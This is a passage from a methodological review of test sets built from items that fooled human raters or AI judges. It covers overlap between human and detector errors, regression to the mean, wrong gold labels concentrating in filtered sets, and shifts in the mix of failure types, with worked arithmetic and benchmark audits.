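Hive and people differed much more on genuine art. Hive flagged none of the human works as AI-made, while expert artists flagged 21%, often because they took a human artist's mistake for a machine's. The experts overtook Hive when the researchers treated the AI images with Glaze, a tool that subtly alters a picture to confuse AI models. Hive missed 21% of the treated images and the experts missed 9%. Using either Hive's verdict or the experts', whichever was more confident, gave 92.5% accuracy on treated images, better than either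 alone, but 92.2% on untreated images, well below Hive's 98.0%.

Recent results on video are mixed. *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) presents a test set of videos of people speaking in public, made with seven current AI generators. Viewers caught 52.6% of the fakes, compared with 74.5% in an older collection, Celeb-DF++. All nine detectors tested also did worse on the new videos, by between 18 and 45 points. But among the seven generators, the one that fooled people most was one of the easier ones for detectors. People were right about only 25.2% of its videos, while detectors scored from 79.5 to 83.8. Selecting the videos that fooled viewers would therefore have favored fakes that detectors handle comparatively well.

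Other researchers have looked at image quality, which is only a rough guide to whether an image fools people. *MiraGe* (2025) tested its own detector on 1,000 images from each of three models and scored how well the images matched their prompts. The detector's accuracy was 97.5% on images from the model with the lowest score and 93.5% on images from the model with the highest. Three models are too few to establish a trend, and an image can match its prompt without looking real.

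Gushchin and colleagues used more generators and found no simple relationship between a generator's quality and how hard its output was to detect. They ranked seven of the strongest with automatic models of human preference. The lowest-ranked generator was the easiest to detect, with a detection score of 0.93, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But the hardest, at 0.61, ranked fourth, and the top-ranked one scored 0.83. *Your One-Stop Solution for AI-Generated Video Detection* (2026) reports that detectors trained on high-quality generators often did better as some measures of video quality rose. Whether the test videos resembled the detector's training data mattered more.

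### Comparisons item by item

People and detectors could each miss half of a generator's images without missing the same ones, so averages for whole generators may not show whether the same items fool both. To test this directly, researchers need to record both verdicts on every item, and few have published results in that form.

*Interpretable facial dynamics as behavioral and perceptual traces of deepfakes* (2026) reports phi for viewers and a simple classifier. Phi was 0.33 on 40 videos that people had actually judged. In the earlier example, a phi of 0.33 would double the detector's miss rate, from 20% on the pool to 40% on the filtered set. However, an estimate from 40 videos is very uncertain. Phi was 0.00 on a set of 94 videos and 0.10 on a set of 464, but the researchers used predicted human judgments for both sets, and the larger one included videos the classifier was trained on.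 *Beyond Seeing Is Believing* (2026) describes several earlier studies in which people and deepfake detectors made complementary errors, which would mean low overlap.

The agreement rates reported by Ippolito and colleagues also suggest little overlap between the excerpts that fool people and those that fool detectors. Two judges who are usually right will often agree even if their errors are unrelated. On the longest excerpts, the raters were right about 71% of the time and the detectors 79% to 88%. With independent errors, two raters would agree on about 59% of excerpts, and a rater and a detector on 62% to 66%. In the study, pairs of raters agreed on 59%, and raters agreed with detectors on 61% to 70%. The raters' errors were barely related even to one another, so a filter based on them would have selected excerpts largely by chance.

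A larger set of judgments gives clearer evidence of overlap. In the study by Shi and colleagues, groups of raters and the Sonnet model were each wrong on more than a third of the 3,957 items, and both were wrong on 22.0%. If their errors were independent, both would have been wrong on only 13.0% (phi is about 0.39). Sonnet was wrong on 59% of the items that people misjudged and on 20% of those they judged correctly. Keeping only the items that people misjudged would have made this test much harder for Sonnet. Some of the overlap may come from wrong gold labels, which make people and Sonnet look mistaken when both are right.

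Yang, He and colleagues collected software bugs that human reviewers had either caught or missed. The best AI reviewer did worse on the missed bugs, which also suggests that what fools people overlaps with what is hard for automatic detectors, though the missed and caught bugs may differ in other ways.

The overlap looks weaker for factual errors. On the 280 sentences where Jain and colleagues' AI fact-checker was least confident, its accuracy was 27 points below its overall level. People's accuracy on the same sentences was only 4 points below the overall accuracy of single raters and 9 points below that of majority votes. This comparison selects sentences that are hard for the AI, whereas a human-error filter selects items that are hard for people, but weak overlap in one direction means weak overlap in the other.

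AI judges of factual errors also differ from each other, so a result for one may not hold for another. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026) gave several models 2,675 answers and asked whether each one conflicted with its source text or went beyond it. OpenAI's gpt-6-sol and a cheaper model labelled pplx both scored about 82.7% overall. But gpt-6-sol missed 5.9% of the faulty answers and wrongly flagged 28.8% of the sound ones, while pplx missed 31.5% and wrongly flagged 3.2%. On a test made only of wrong answers that had fooled people, gpt-6-sol would probably look far better than pplx, despite their equal overall scores.

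### When to expect the same errors

People and detectors are most likely to fail on the same items when they have to use the same evidence. A false date or a faulty step in an argument usually leaves no statistical trace, so an AI fact-checker or critic has to find the error from the content, as a human reviewer does, and both can miss a subtle fallacy. In the reading test QuALITY, language models also scored lower on the questions that hurried readers got wrong. A model's training may still cover facts that a rater doesn't know, which would help explain why the overlap between human and model errors was weaker in fact-checking.

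Missing evidence also makes items harder for both people and detectors. In the study by Ippolito and colleagues, both did worse on shorter excerpts, which gave them less to go on. A detector trained on human verdicts is likely to repeat people's errors, as a reward model does.

A detector that uses traces people can't perceive should make different errors than people do. *Human vs. AI* (2024) describes an image detector that was almost perfect at full resolution, even on pictures that looked like photographs to people. It did worse than the average participant after the researchers shrank some of the AI-made images. Many websites shrink pictures automatically, so an image that is easy for a detector in its original form could be hard in the form that people actually see.

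Lower resolution can also make deepfakes harder for people to detect. In *Deepfake Synthesis vs. Detection* (2026), people and a detector called Xception both scored more than eight points higher on high-resolution videos than on low-resolution ones, while detectors on average gained only 1.9 points. The low-resolution videos that fool people would therefore probably overlap more with Xception's errors than with those of the other detectors.

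A trace that people cannot see helps only a detector that has learned to use it. Liang and colleagues compared fake videos generated from text alone with fakes that began from a real image. Starting from an image made the fakes easier for the seven conventional detectors, whose average score rose from 33.4 to 50.9, but harder for general models that had received extra training in detection, which caught 70.5% of the text-only fakes and 42.7% of those that began from an image. Probes have the same limitation. One probe worked on deliberately planted errors but failed on errors that arose from ordinary training.

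## How many of the selected items are noise or wrong labels?

An item can pass a human-error filter by chance or because its gold label is wrong, even if it isn't especially deceptive. Under ordinary conditions, such items can make up more than half of a filtered set.

### Regression to the mean

Items with the most extreme results in one round of measurements usually land closer to the average when measured again, because the luck that helped produce the extremes doesn't repeat. This is called regression to the mean, and it affects any filter that keeps items because a handful of raters got them wrong.

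The size of the effect depends on how the misjudgement rate p varies across the pool. A convenient assumption is that p follows a Beta distribution, a family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. Its two parameters, a and b, give a mean of a/(a + b), and a larger sum a + b means that the items are more alike. Beta(2,6), for example, has a mean of 25% and a density proportional to p(1 − p)⁵, so most items in such a pool fool few people.

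If the builder keeps every item that fooled both of two raters, an item with misjudgement rate p passes with probability p². Multiplying the density of p by p² gives a curve proportional to p³(1 − p)⁵, which is Beta(4,6), with a mean of 4/10. A new rater from the same group will therefore misjudge a kept item 40% of the time. Each additional fooled rater adds one to the first parameter, so the rate for items that fooled all k raters is (2 + k)/(8 + k).

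| Rule | Share of items that pass | Chance that a new rater is fooled | Share of kept items that fool most people |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | 25% | 6% |
| Two of two | 8.3% | 40% | 25% |
| Three of three | 3.3% | 45% | 38% |
| Five of five | 0.8% | 54% | 61% |
| Ten of ten | 0.06% | 67% | 93% |

The selecting raters misjudged 100% of the kept items because the rule required it. In the table, which assumes a Beta(2,6) pool, most people would judge three quarters of the items kept by two raters correctly. Yan and colleagues used a two-of-two rule for the Chameleon images, and Liang and colleagues used a five-of-five rule for their crisis videos. Their pools may have been more deceptive than Beta(2,6), so the table's figures don't transfer directly. But if luck played any part in the selection, the recorded 100% overstates how often the kept items would fool other raters.

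The earlier example with 300 wrong answers has the same problem. Its counts (120 answers fooled no rater, 90 fooled one, 60 fooled two and 30 fooled all three) exactly match a Beta(1,2) distribution. Under that distribution, a new rater would accept half of the answers that fooled two raters and two thirds of those that fooled three. The new rater would therefore accept 50 of the 90 kept answers, or 56%, while the original raters accepted 78% on average.

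How far the rate falls depends mostly on how much the items differ. Suppose items fool raters 25% of the time on average, and the filter uses a two-of-two rule. Under Beta(0.2,0.6), where most items fool either almost nobody or almost everybody, a new rater would be fooled by the selected items 79% of the time. Under Beta(20,60), where all items are about equally deceptive, a new rater would be fooled only 27% of the time, because the filter has selected items almost entirely by chance. The study by Ippolito and colleagues was close to this second case, since its raters' errors were barely related to one another.

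Showing that a particular item fools people therefore takes a lot of data. Under Beta(2,6), only about one wrong answer in 1,770 would fool ten of ten raters, so a set of 200 would need about 350,000 wrong answers. Estimating the average rate at which the whole set fools people takes much less data. One fresh rating for each of 200 items would give that rate to within about seven percentage points.

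### Wrong labels

Collecting new ratings corrects for luck but doesn't reveal wrong gold labels, because competent new raters will disagree with a wrong label just as the old ones did. Even a small number of mislabeled items in the pool can make up a large share of the filtered set.

In a hypothetical pool of 10,000 yes/no items, 5% have the wrong gold label. Three raters judge each item independently, and each is right 85% of the time. The majority is right with probability 0.85³ + 3 × 0.85² × 0.15 ≈ 0.9393, and wrong with probability 0.0607. The filter keeps an item if the majority contradicts its label. It therefore keeps about 9,500 × 0.0607 ≈ 577 correctly labelled items that the raters got wrong, and 500 × 0.9393 ≈ 470 mislabelled items that they got right. About 45% of the 1,047 selected items are mislabelled.

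If e is the share of wrong labels in the pool and q is the probability that the majority of raters is right, the mislabelled share of the filtered set is eq/(eq + (1 − e)(1 − q)). The table gives this share for three raters.

| Wrong labels in the pool | Raters 65% right | Raters 75% right | Raters 85% right | Raters 95% right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1% | 3% | 7% | 41% |
| 1% | 3% | 5% | 14% | 58% |
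| 5% | 12% | 22% | 45% | 88% |
| 10% | 22% | 38% | 63% | 94% |

More accurate raters leave a larger share of wrong labels in the filtered set, because they make fewer real mistakes but still contradict nearly all of the wrong labels. If raters are only guessing, the filter doesn't increase the share of wrong labels, but it may select items that raters got wrong by chance.

Labels can be very clean. For *ATBench* (2026), a test of systems that judge whether an AI agent behaved safely, five reviewers checked all 1,000 records and changed only five of the safe/unsafe labels, or 0.5%. But they also made 165 corrections to the more detailed labels on 129 of the unsafe records, and 67 of those corrections were to the type of failure. Test builders who need each item's failure type should expect many more wrong labels than those who need only a safe/unsafe verdict.

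Running the filter twice increases the share of wrong labels. If three new raters judged the 1,047 kept items, and the builder again kept those where the majority contradicted the label, 441 items with wrong labels and 35 with correct ones would remain. The set would be 93% mislabelled, although every item in it had apparently fooled two separate panels.

These figures exaggerate the effect because they assume that every item is equally difficult. Some correctly labelled items are hard and will survive repeated rounds. If raters' error rates average 15% but vary between items according to Beta(1.2, 6.8), 36% of the selected items are mislabelled after one round and 68% after two.

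A filter that keeps only bad outputs is vulnerable to correct answers mislabelled as wrong. In the earlier example, suppose that 15 of the 300 answers labelled wrong were actually correct. Most raters accepted 620 of the 700 correct answers, and at that rate about 13 of the 15 would pass the filter and make up about 15% of the 90 kept answers. This share is well below 45%, mainly because the raters in that example were fooled more often.

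Wrong labels also narrow the gap between good and bad detectors' scores. On a yes/no set that is 45% mislabelled, a perfect detector would score 55%, and a detector that guessed would score 50%. A builder who didn't know about the wrong labels would conclude that the items were extremely hard.

### Audits of sets selected on model failures

*Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) measured this concentration of wrong labels directly. It used ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, because people have relabelled its 50,000 validation images twice. Researchers can therefore apply any filter and count the wrong labels among the images that remain. The adversaries were image classifiers, not people.

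According to one of the relabellings, 11.1% of all the images had a wrong label, compared with 28% of the images that a single classifier got wrong and 61% of the 1,892 that all 66 classifiers got wrong. Only 11% of those 1,892 were what a builder would want, which is a correctly labelled picture of a single object for which no classifier named a class that was present.

The classifiers failed consistently on these images, predicting the original label only 0.7% of the time when Guo gave them eight new random crops of each one. Most of the labels were wrong, so persistent failure is not proof of difficulty. Guo also ranked images by how little confidence classifiers had in the label, a common way to find label errors. At the same cutoff, this method picked out 77% of the same images. A strict failure filter thus works almost like a tool for finding label errors, except that the builder keeps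 the images it selects instead of discarding them.

A second collection, CIFAR-10, shows that filtering with very accurate classifiers can select a high proportion of mislabelled images even when few labels are wrong. Only 0.8% of its test labels disagree with the most common human answer, yet about half of the few images that survived the strictest filters were mislabelled (7 of 13 in one case). Guo suggests that the most accurate of these classifiers hardly ever miss a correctly labelled image, so few such images pass the filter.

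The best-known audit of a difficult test is FutureHouse's 2025 check of the chemistry and biology questions in *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a set of 2,500 expert-level questions. Guo lists the exam among the tests whose questions all current models had to fail, so its builders selected questions that models got wrong, rather than ones that humans did. FutureHouse, a company that builds AI research agents, found that published literature contradicted about 29% of the answers it checked, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. Experts had spent only a few minutes on each question when the exam was built, and its builders hadn't required a full accuracy check. The builders later checked a health-focused subset themselves and put the rate at 18%.

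In a larger, later review, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) could confirm only 668 of the 2,500 questions as they stood, repaired 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. The uncertain questions are not necessarily wrong, and some repairs may have concerned the worked solution rather than the answer, so these counts may overstate the error rate. The models' scores are better evidence. On questions where the problem or the official answer had been wrong, the accuracy of eight models rose by 30 to 40 points after the correction, so many of their original failures were due to errors in the test.

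None of this shows how much the filter contributed, because nobody audited the questions that the builders rejected because models answered them correctly. Hard questions are error-prone even without a filter. Mathematicians wrote and vetted FrontierMath's exceptionally difficult problems, yet Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that a 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of them. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in the programming test SWE-Bench Pro are broken. If 30% of the labels in a pool of yes/no items were wrong, filtering it with three raters who were each right 85% of the time would produce a set that was 87% mislabelled.

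*From Small to Large* (2026) compared how often an audit faulted the answer keys in two groups of medical questions. An AI auditor checked the keys without knowing how any model had answered, and a second reviewer tried to defend each key the auditor criticized. The criticism stood for 60 (13%) of the 445 questions on which four leading models disagreed with each other. It stood for 59 (63%) of the 94 questions that all twelve models missed and where at least eight of them gave the same answer in place of the key's. Many of the criticisms across the audit were about ambiguity rather than plain error. The auditor was also a language model, so it may have shared the mistakes of the models that missed the questions, and doctors have not yet settled the disputed ones.

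*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 programming tasks, chosen because the model o3 had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and 59.4% of the 138 had serious flaws, most often tests that rejected correct programs. An earlier panel of three experts per task had approved all 500. OpenAI did not audit the other 362 tasks in the same way, so the rate for the whole benchmark could be 16% or higher.

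Removing bad items after selection appears to have prevented a high error rate in two datasets. For ImageNet-A, another set of images that a classifier got wrong, people afterwards picked out clear pictures of single objects. When Guo had an annotator check a sample of 200 images blind, 10% of the labels that the annotator could decide were wrong, about the same as in ImageNet as a whole. This result is less certain because it relies on one person, who found 60 of the images unclear. AdVQA, a set of questions about pictures that had fooled a model, left out questions that annotators considered invalid. It had a smaller share of disputed answers than an ordinary set (10.5% against 19.2%).

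### A set selected on human failures

Audits are much scarcer for test sets whose items were selected because people got them wrong. The main example is GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult four-option science questions. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues, 2026), it keeps questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong.

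Estimates of the share of flawed questions are lower than the arithmetic above might suggest. For *FindTheFlaws* (2025), new experts reviewed the 198 questions and marked seven (3.5%) as unreliable. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) looked for questions where stronger models converge on an answer other than the official one, and found six among 165. Those six could have wrong official answers, or they could be well-made questions that mislead strong models too. LabIndex, an online catalogue of AI tests, cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that about 8% of the questions may be invalid.

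The likely reason is that non-experts decide whether a question is hard, and experts confirm the answer. In the yes/no example with 1,047 kept items, suppose that two experts who are each right 95% of the time must also agree with the label. An item with a wrong label would pass both only once in 400 times, and the mislabelled share would fall from 45% to about 0.2%. Real experts do less well, probably because their mistakes aren't independent. Specialists who learned the same misconception will approve each other's wrong answers.

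GPQA Diamond consists of exam questions, and there seems to be no comparable audit of AI answers or summaries selected because raters misjudged them. Wrong labels are probably a greater risk in such a set than among fakes of known origin, since the raters may know something that the author of the gold label did not.

### Human scores that follow from the rule

GPQA Diamond also shows why a human score on a filtered set can mislead. Three non-experts tried each question, and the set includes only questions that at least two of them got wrong. Their recorded score on the set therefore could not exceed 33%, however easy the questions were for other people.

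If every question were equally difficult and each of three non-experts had a 50% chance of answering it correctly, half of the questions would get at most one correct answer by chance, and the rule would keep those. A quarter of the kept questions would have no correct answers and three quarters would have one, so the recorded score would be 25%, the same as guessing on a four-option test. Three new people from the same group would still get half of the kept questions right on average.

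The rule raises the experts' recorded score, which LabIndex lists as 81.3% on Diamond, compared with 65% on GPQA as a whole. The Diamond score is below 100% because the builders also admitted questions that one expert had missed through a clear mistake. The gap between experts and non-experts on Diamond is therefore partly a result of selecting questions by both groups' answers.

Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* lists a score of 96.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 198 questions, alongside scores of 65% for experts and 34% for skilled non-experts. Zollicoffer and colleagues report those two human scores for the full GPQA set, not for the 198 questions. The model's score is good evidence that it can answer difficult science questions, but its lead over the human scores doesn't measure how much better than people it is at science questions generally.

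Filtering can also make a detector look better than people when it is not. In the example with 300 wrong answers, raters accepted 33% of them. A detector that also misses 33%, with errors unrelated to the raters', is exactly as good as a single rater. On the 90 filtered answers it still misses 33%, but the original raters accepted 78%, so the detector appears 45 points better. Using new raters removes only part of this advantage. They would accept 56% of the filtered answers, because they share some of the first raters' weaknesses, and the detector would still appear 23 points better.

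Chameleon is an extreme case of this. Its two annotators, by construction, caught none of its AI-made images, so even PatchCraft, which caught 1.4%, outperformed them. Selection can also make people look better than they are, as it did on the sentences where Jain and colleagues' AI fact-checker was least confident. Researchers have to compare a detector with people on the source pool, or a random sample of it, to find out whether it is better than people in general.

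## Does the selection favour particular kinds of failure?

Raters miss some kinds of failure more often than others, so a human-error filter changes the mix of failures. Suppose 70% of a generator's errors are fabricated facts, which a rater misses 20% of the time, and 30% are subtle fallacies, which a rater misses 60% of the time. Out of 1,000 errors, the rater misses 140 fabricated facts and 180 fallacies. Fallacies are 30% of the errors in the pool but 56% of the 320 errors the filter keeps.

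In general, if failure type i makes up a share sᵢ of the errors in the pool, and raters miss it with probability mᵢ, its share of the filtered set is

sᵢmᵢ / (s₁m₁ + s₂m₂ + … + sₙmₙ),

where n is the number of failure types. Only the ratios between the misjudgement rates matter. If raters missed 10% of the fabricated facts and 30% of the fallacies, the filter would keep half as many errors, but 56% of them would still be fallacies. If raters missed every type equally often, the mix wouldn't change at all.

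When several raters judge each item, mᵢ has to be the probability that an error of type i passes the panel's rule. Stricter rules change the mix more:

| Raters who must miss the error | Share of fallacies if errors of a type are equally deceptive | Share of fallacies if they vary |
|---|---|---|
| One of one | 56% | 56% |
| At least two of three | 73% | 65% |
| Three of three | 92% | 81% |

The last column assumes that misjudgement rates follow Beta(1,4) for fabricated facts and Beta(3,2) for fallacies, with the same averages of 20% and 60%. In this example, requiring a unanimous panel nearly eliminates fabricated facts.

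A change in the mix of failure types can also reverse the ranking of two detectors. Suppose detector A catches 90% of fabricated facts and 50% of fallacies, while detector B catches 50% of fabricated facts and 90% of fallacies. A catches 78% of the errors in the pool and B catches 62%. On the set filtered by one rater, A catches 67.5% and B catches 72.5%, even though each detector catches kept and discarded errors of the same type at the same rate. Some of the overlap between human and detector errors could therefore come from a shared weakness on one failure type.

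### Reading questions that hurried readers got wrong

Builders usually discard the items that people judge correctly, so nobody can compare the mix of items before and after selection. Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) kept both groups in *QuALITY* and described them in detail. Their test has four-option questions about texts of roughly 1,500 to 6,000 words, mostly science fiction stories. They hired 22 writers and paid a bonus for questions that hurried readers got wrong but unhurried readers got right.

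Five people saw each question and its options, then had 40 seconds to search the text and five more seconds to choose an answer. Another three or five people read the whole text without a time limit. The researchers used the majority answer among these unhurried readers and the question writer as the gold label. They dropped questions that had no majority answer or that most unhurried readers found ambiguous or unanswerable. Of the 6,737 questions left, they classed 3,360 (49.9%) as hard because most of the hurried readers had got them wrong.

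The selection favoured questions about fiction. Hurried readers failed on 54.7% of these, compared with 40.0% of those about articles from the magazine *Slate* and 26.2% of those about miscellaneous non-fiction. Fiction therefore rose from 75% of all questions to 82% of the hard ones, while miscellaneous non-fiction fell from 8% to 4%. Length may explain part of this, since the researchers had to shorten about 40% of the fiction texts to fit the maximum length, and a long text is harder to search in 40 seconds.

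The question word made little difference. The hard share was 52% for "what" and "how" questions, 50% for "why" and 47% for "who". The highest was 60%, for questions such as "how long" and "how many", but there were only 126 of those. Across all ten categories, the differences were about as large as chance would produce.

Pang and colleagues also labeled 500 random questions by the reasoning they required. A question could have more than one label.

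| Reasoning required | Hard questions (of 251) | Easy questions (of 249) |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the best description | 89 | 77 |
| Explaining why something happened | 73 | 83 |
| Interpretation or symbolism | 76 | 63 |
| How something happened | 25 | 19 |
| Identifying an event | 17 | 18 |
| Identifying a person | 11 | 17 |
| Finding the exception | 13 | 6 |
| Relation between characters or things | 12 | 7 |
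| Finishing a phrase | 3 | 12 |
| Six rarer types combined | 26 | 32 |

The common types appear about equally often in both columns. The biggest relative differences are based on small counts, and with 15 types a couple of gaps this large could easily be luck. They are plausible, though, because a keyword search can find a phrase quickly, while finding the exception means checking every option.

The filter was also only slightly better than chance at selecting questions that require understanding a long text, the kind its builders wanted. Unhurried readers said they needed at least a third of the text for 26.1% of the hard questions and 21.7% of the easy ones.

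A hurried reader may answer wrongly because they guessed, not because they were misled. Someone who guesses among four options is wrong 75% of the time, and most of a panel of five guessers will be wrong on about 90% of questions. People may simply have lacked the time to answer many of the hard questions. When three new readers per question had unlimited time, their majority answer was right on 89.1% of the hard questions and 97.0% of the easy ones. Doubtful labels may explain some of the remaining gap, since individual readers were slightly less likely to call a hard question clear and answerable (92.8% against 95.1%).

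The best model in 2021 scored 55.4% on all the test questions and 46.1% on the hard ones, which implies about 64% on the easy ones. Pang and colleagues also gave the same type of model only the question and the options. It scored 43.3% overall and 38.2% on the hard questions, which implies about 48% on the easy ones. The gap between easy and hard questions was 18 points with excerpts from the text and 10 points without any text. These models are long out of date, but more than half of the gap had nothing to do with finding information in the text. The correct option was easier to guess in the easy questions, and hurried readers could have guessed it too. The filter seems to have removed questions with giveaway wording, which doesn't show up in comparisons of question words or reasoning types.

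### Errors that AI judges missed

The filter in *QuALITY* hardly changed the mix of question types, but a filter based on AI judges' mistakes greatly changed the mix of error types in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*. Each of the 2,092 items in that paper pairs a correct answer with a flawed one, and the judge has to pick the better answer. GPT-4o planted one of four types of error in each flawed answer. There are two hard subsets. One contains the items that at least one of seven judges got wrong. For the other, Gemini 2.5 Pro made the two answers closer in quality, without using the judges' errors.

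| Planted error | Full pool | Hard subset chosen by judges' errors | Hard subset constructed by Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated fact | 523 (25%) | 152 (62.0%) | 39 (28.1%) |
| Reversed logic | 523 (25%) | 16 (6.5%) | 35 (25.2%) |
| Overclaim | 523 (25%) | 38 (15.5%) | 35 (25.2%) |
| Omitted condition | 523 (25%) | 39 (15.9%) | 30 (21.6%) |

Measured against the full pool, which is the right baseline, selection by judges' errors raised the share of items with fabricated facts from 25% to 62%. At least one judge failed on 29% of the items with fabricated facts, 7% of those with overclaims or omissions, and 3% of those with reversed logic. Gemini worked from a stratified sample of the balanced pool, so the constructed subset stayed close to balanced, and its 28% share of fabricated facts is not independent evidence about which errors are hard.

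One judge's failure was enough to include an item, so the weakest judges determined much of the selection. Within the subset chosen by judges' errors, GPT-4o-mini was right on 12.5% of the items with fabricated facts, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right on 92.4%. On items with omitted conditions, GPT-4o-mini was right slightly more often, at 62.8% against 59.2%. These accuracies imply that selecting on GPT-4o-mini's errors alone would have produced a set with roughly 76% fabricated facts, while selecting on Sonnet's alone would have produced one with about 34% fabricated facts and 47% omissions. These estimates are approximate because the accuracies average over both orders of presenting the two answers, while the selection used only one order.

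Other AI reviewers caught factual errors more often than any other type. In *Cross-Context Review* (2026), reviewers based on language models caught 40% to 50% of factual errors but only 9% to 18% of contextual errors. Selecting the errors they missed would have reduced the share of factual errors relative to contextual ones. Their task was different, since they examined code, documents and scripts rather than choosing between two short answers. A broad label such as "factual error" is therefore a poor guide to how often a reviewer will miss the error.

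### Errors that people missed

Comparable data on people are scarce. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) gives an early comparison by type of error. Crowdworkers checked language models' answers for several kinds of error and were told to look up facts on Google or Wikipedia. The researchers then checked a subset more carefully themselves, for comparison. They found factual errors in 20.3% of ordinary answers, while the crowdworkers reported them in 4.3%. For irrelevant content, the figures were 10.2% and 6.3%.

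The crowdworkers caught at most 21% of the factual errors, even if all their reports were correct, compared with 62% of the irrelevant content. A filter based on their judgments would therefore have shifted the mix toward errors that take effort to check. However, the researchers checked only about 60 ordinary answers, so each percentage is based on only a handful of errors.

More recent evidence from medicine suggests much smaller differences. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarizes an experiment that Biro and colleagues published in 2025. Twenty primary care doctors edited AI-written replies to 18 patient messages, and four of the replies contained errors. On average, the doctors missed two thirds of the flawed replies, and only one doctor dealt with all four. According to Epocrates, between 13 and 15 doctors missed each error, so the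 miss rates ranged from 65% to 75%. If doctors missed one type of failure 65% of the time and another 75% of the time, and the two were equally common in the pool, filtering would change the mix from 50:50 to only 46:54.

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, cite what appears to be the same experiment as evidence that doctors catch omissions about as often as objective errors. AI judges, however, are much worse at catching omissions than other errors. Fox and colleagues studied AI scribes, which draft a doctor's notes from a recorded consultation, using pairs of notes that differed by a single error. Eight versions of an AI judge, each with access to the transcript, scored the flawed note below the correct one in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error added or altered something. When the error was an omission, the range was 50% to 63%, where guessing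 would give 50%. This fits Litvak's finding that the seven planted errors that every AI peer reviewer missed were all deletions.

A filter based on doctors' mistakes would thus leave the share of omissions about the same, even though AI judges find omissions hardest. Selecting items that fool people doesn't guarantee a higher share of the failures that matter most for a detector. But doctors missed most errors of both kinds, so a filtered set could still contain many omissions if the pool did.

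Whether the selection favours particular kinds of failure depends partly on how the builder confirms the gold labels. *One note in three* (2026), a survey of three AI scribes already in use, searched for suspected errors and had a panel check them. The panel confirmed 24.6% of the suspected fabrications but only 6.1% of the suspected omissions. If it had confirmed both at the higher rate, omissions would have been the most common type of error. Fox and colleagues cite three earlier audits by human reviewers in which omissions made up 54% to 86% of all errors.

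The panel may have been too strict about omissions, or the search may have produced many weak suspicions. Either way, the builder has to multiply each term in the formula by the probability that the label check confirms an error of that type. A fourfold difference in confirmation rates would change the mix far more than the doctors' nearly equal miss rates.

### Cues that mislead raters

Filtering also selects for style, because raters rely on cues such as a confident tone. Hosking and colleagues tested this reliance by instructing models to answer either authoritatively or cautiously, without showing raters the instructions. They excluded refusals.

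| Style of answer | Factual errors reported by crowdworkers | Factual errors found by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Ordinary | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Assertive answers contained about twice as many factual errors as cautious ones, but crowdworkers reported fewer than a third as many. Cautious answers tended to be shorter and make fewer claims, which probably explains their lower error rate. In a pool with equal numbers of each style, assertive answers would account for 66% of the factual errors and, assuming that all the crowdworkers' reports were right, about four fifths of the errors that crowdworkers missed. The exact proportions are uncertain because the researchers checked only about 60 answers in each style and were not neutral judges of their own hypothesis.

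An overall impression can mislead raters too. Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed crowdworkers an answer that a model had written for a different question. The crowdworkers rightly marked it as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors in it, although they had been told to judge facts regardless of the question. Answers that stay on topic may therefore get less scrutiny.

Speech has similar cues. In *Acoustic-Prosodic and Lexical Cues to Deception and Trust*, Chen, Levitan and colleagues (2020) played raters 5,340 recorded answers to personal questions, such as what the speaker's father did for a living. About half were lies. Three raters judged each answer, and they were right 49.9% of the time, no better than guessing. For 70% of the answers, at least two of the three raters believed the speaker.

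The raters used some valid cues. They distrusted answers with filled pauses such as "um" and hedges such as "sort of", and both were more common in lies. But they trusted fast speech, which had no relation to honesty, and a higher peak pitch, which was more common in lies. Of the 11 vocal cues that affected their trust, they interpreted only three correctly.

The lies that fooled raters were shorter, faster and louder than the ones they caught, and had fewer filled pauses. Chen and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to detect lies. The lies it missed were also short and had few filled pauses, but they were less specific and more like other people's answers to the same question. Selecting the lies that people missed would therefore produce a different set from selecting the lies that the classifier missed. The classifier was weak and the researchers had not optimized it, so a better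 one might miss different lies.

When most people get a question wrong, those who choose the wrong answer are usually more confident than those who choose the right one. *Can People Identify "Deceptive" or "Misleading" Items* (Koriat, 2017) asked students geography questions, such as whether Toronto or Venice is further north. On questions that most students got wrong, average confidence was 69.7% among those who chose the wrong answer and 66.5% among those who chose the right one. On questions that most got right, students who chose the right answer were more confident, averaging 68.8% against 66.3%.

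Koriat argues that people reach these wrong answers by the same process that usually gives them right ones. For example, Canada is generally further north than Italy, but Venice is further north than Toronto. Nothing about such a question feels unusual, so a warning doesn't help much. In another experiment, people compared the lengths of lines and the areas of shapes after learning that exactly half of the pairs misled most viewers. They called 51% of the misleading pairs deceptive and 49% of the others.

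People were better at spotting misleading geography questions once they knew the correct answers. They identified 64% of the most misleading questions as deceptive, but wrongly flagged 35% of the easiest ones. They could also recognize some trick problems, where a wrong answer comes to mind quickly but a little calculation corrects it, calling 45% of them deceptive compared with 20% of ordinary calculation problems. Extra time should therefore help with mistakes caused by haste, but less with those caused by cues that are usually reliable.

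Selecting misleading items can also distort what a test shows about people. Koriat describes a 1994 study by Juslin in which people picked general-knowledge questions they thought would make a good test. Test-takers were strongly overconfident on these questions but not on randomly chosen ones.

### The shortcut in a one-sided filter

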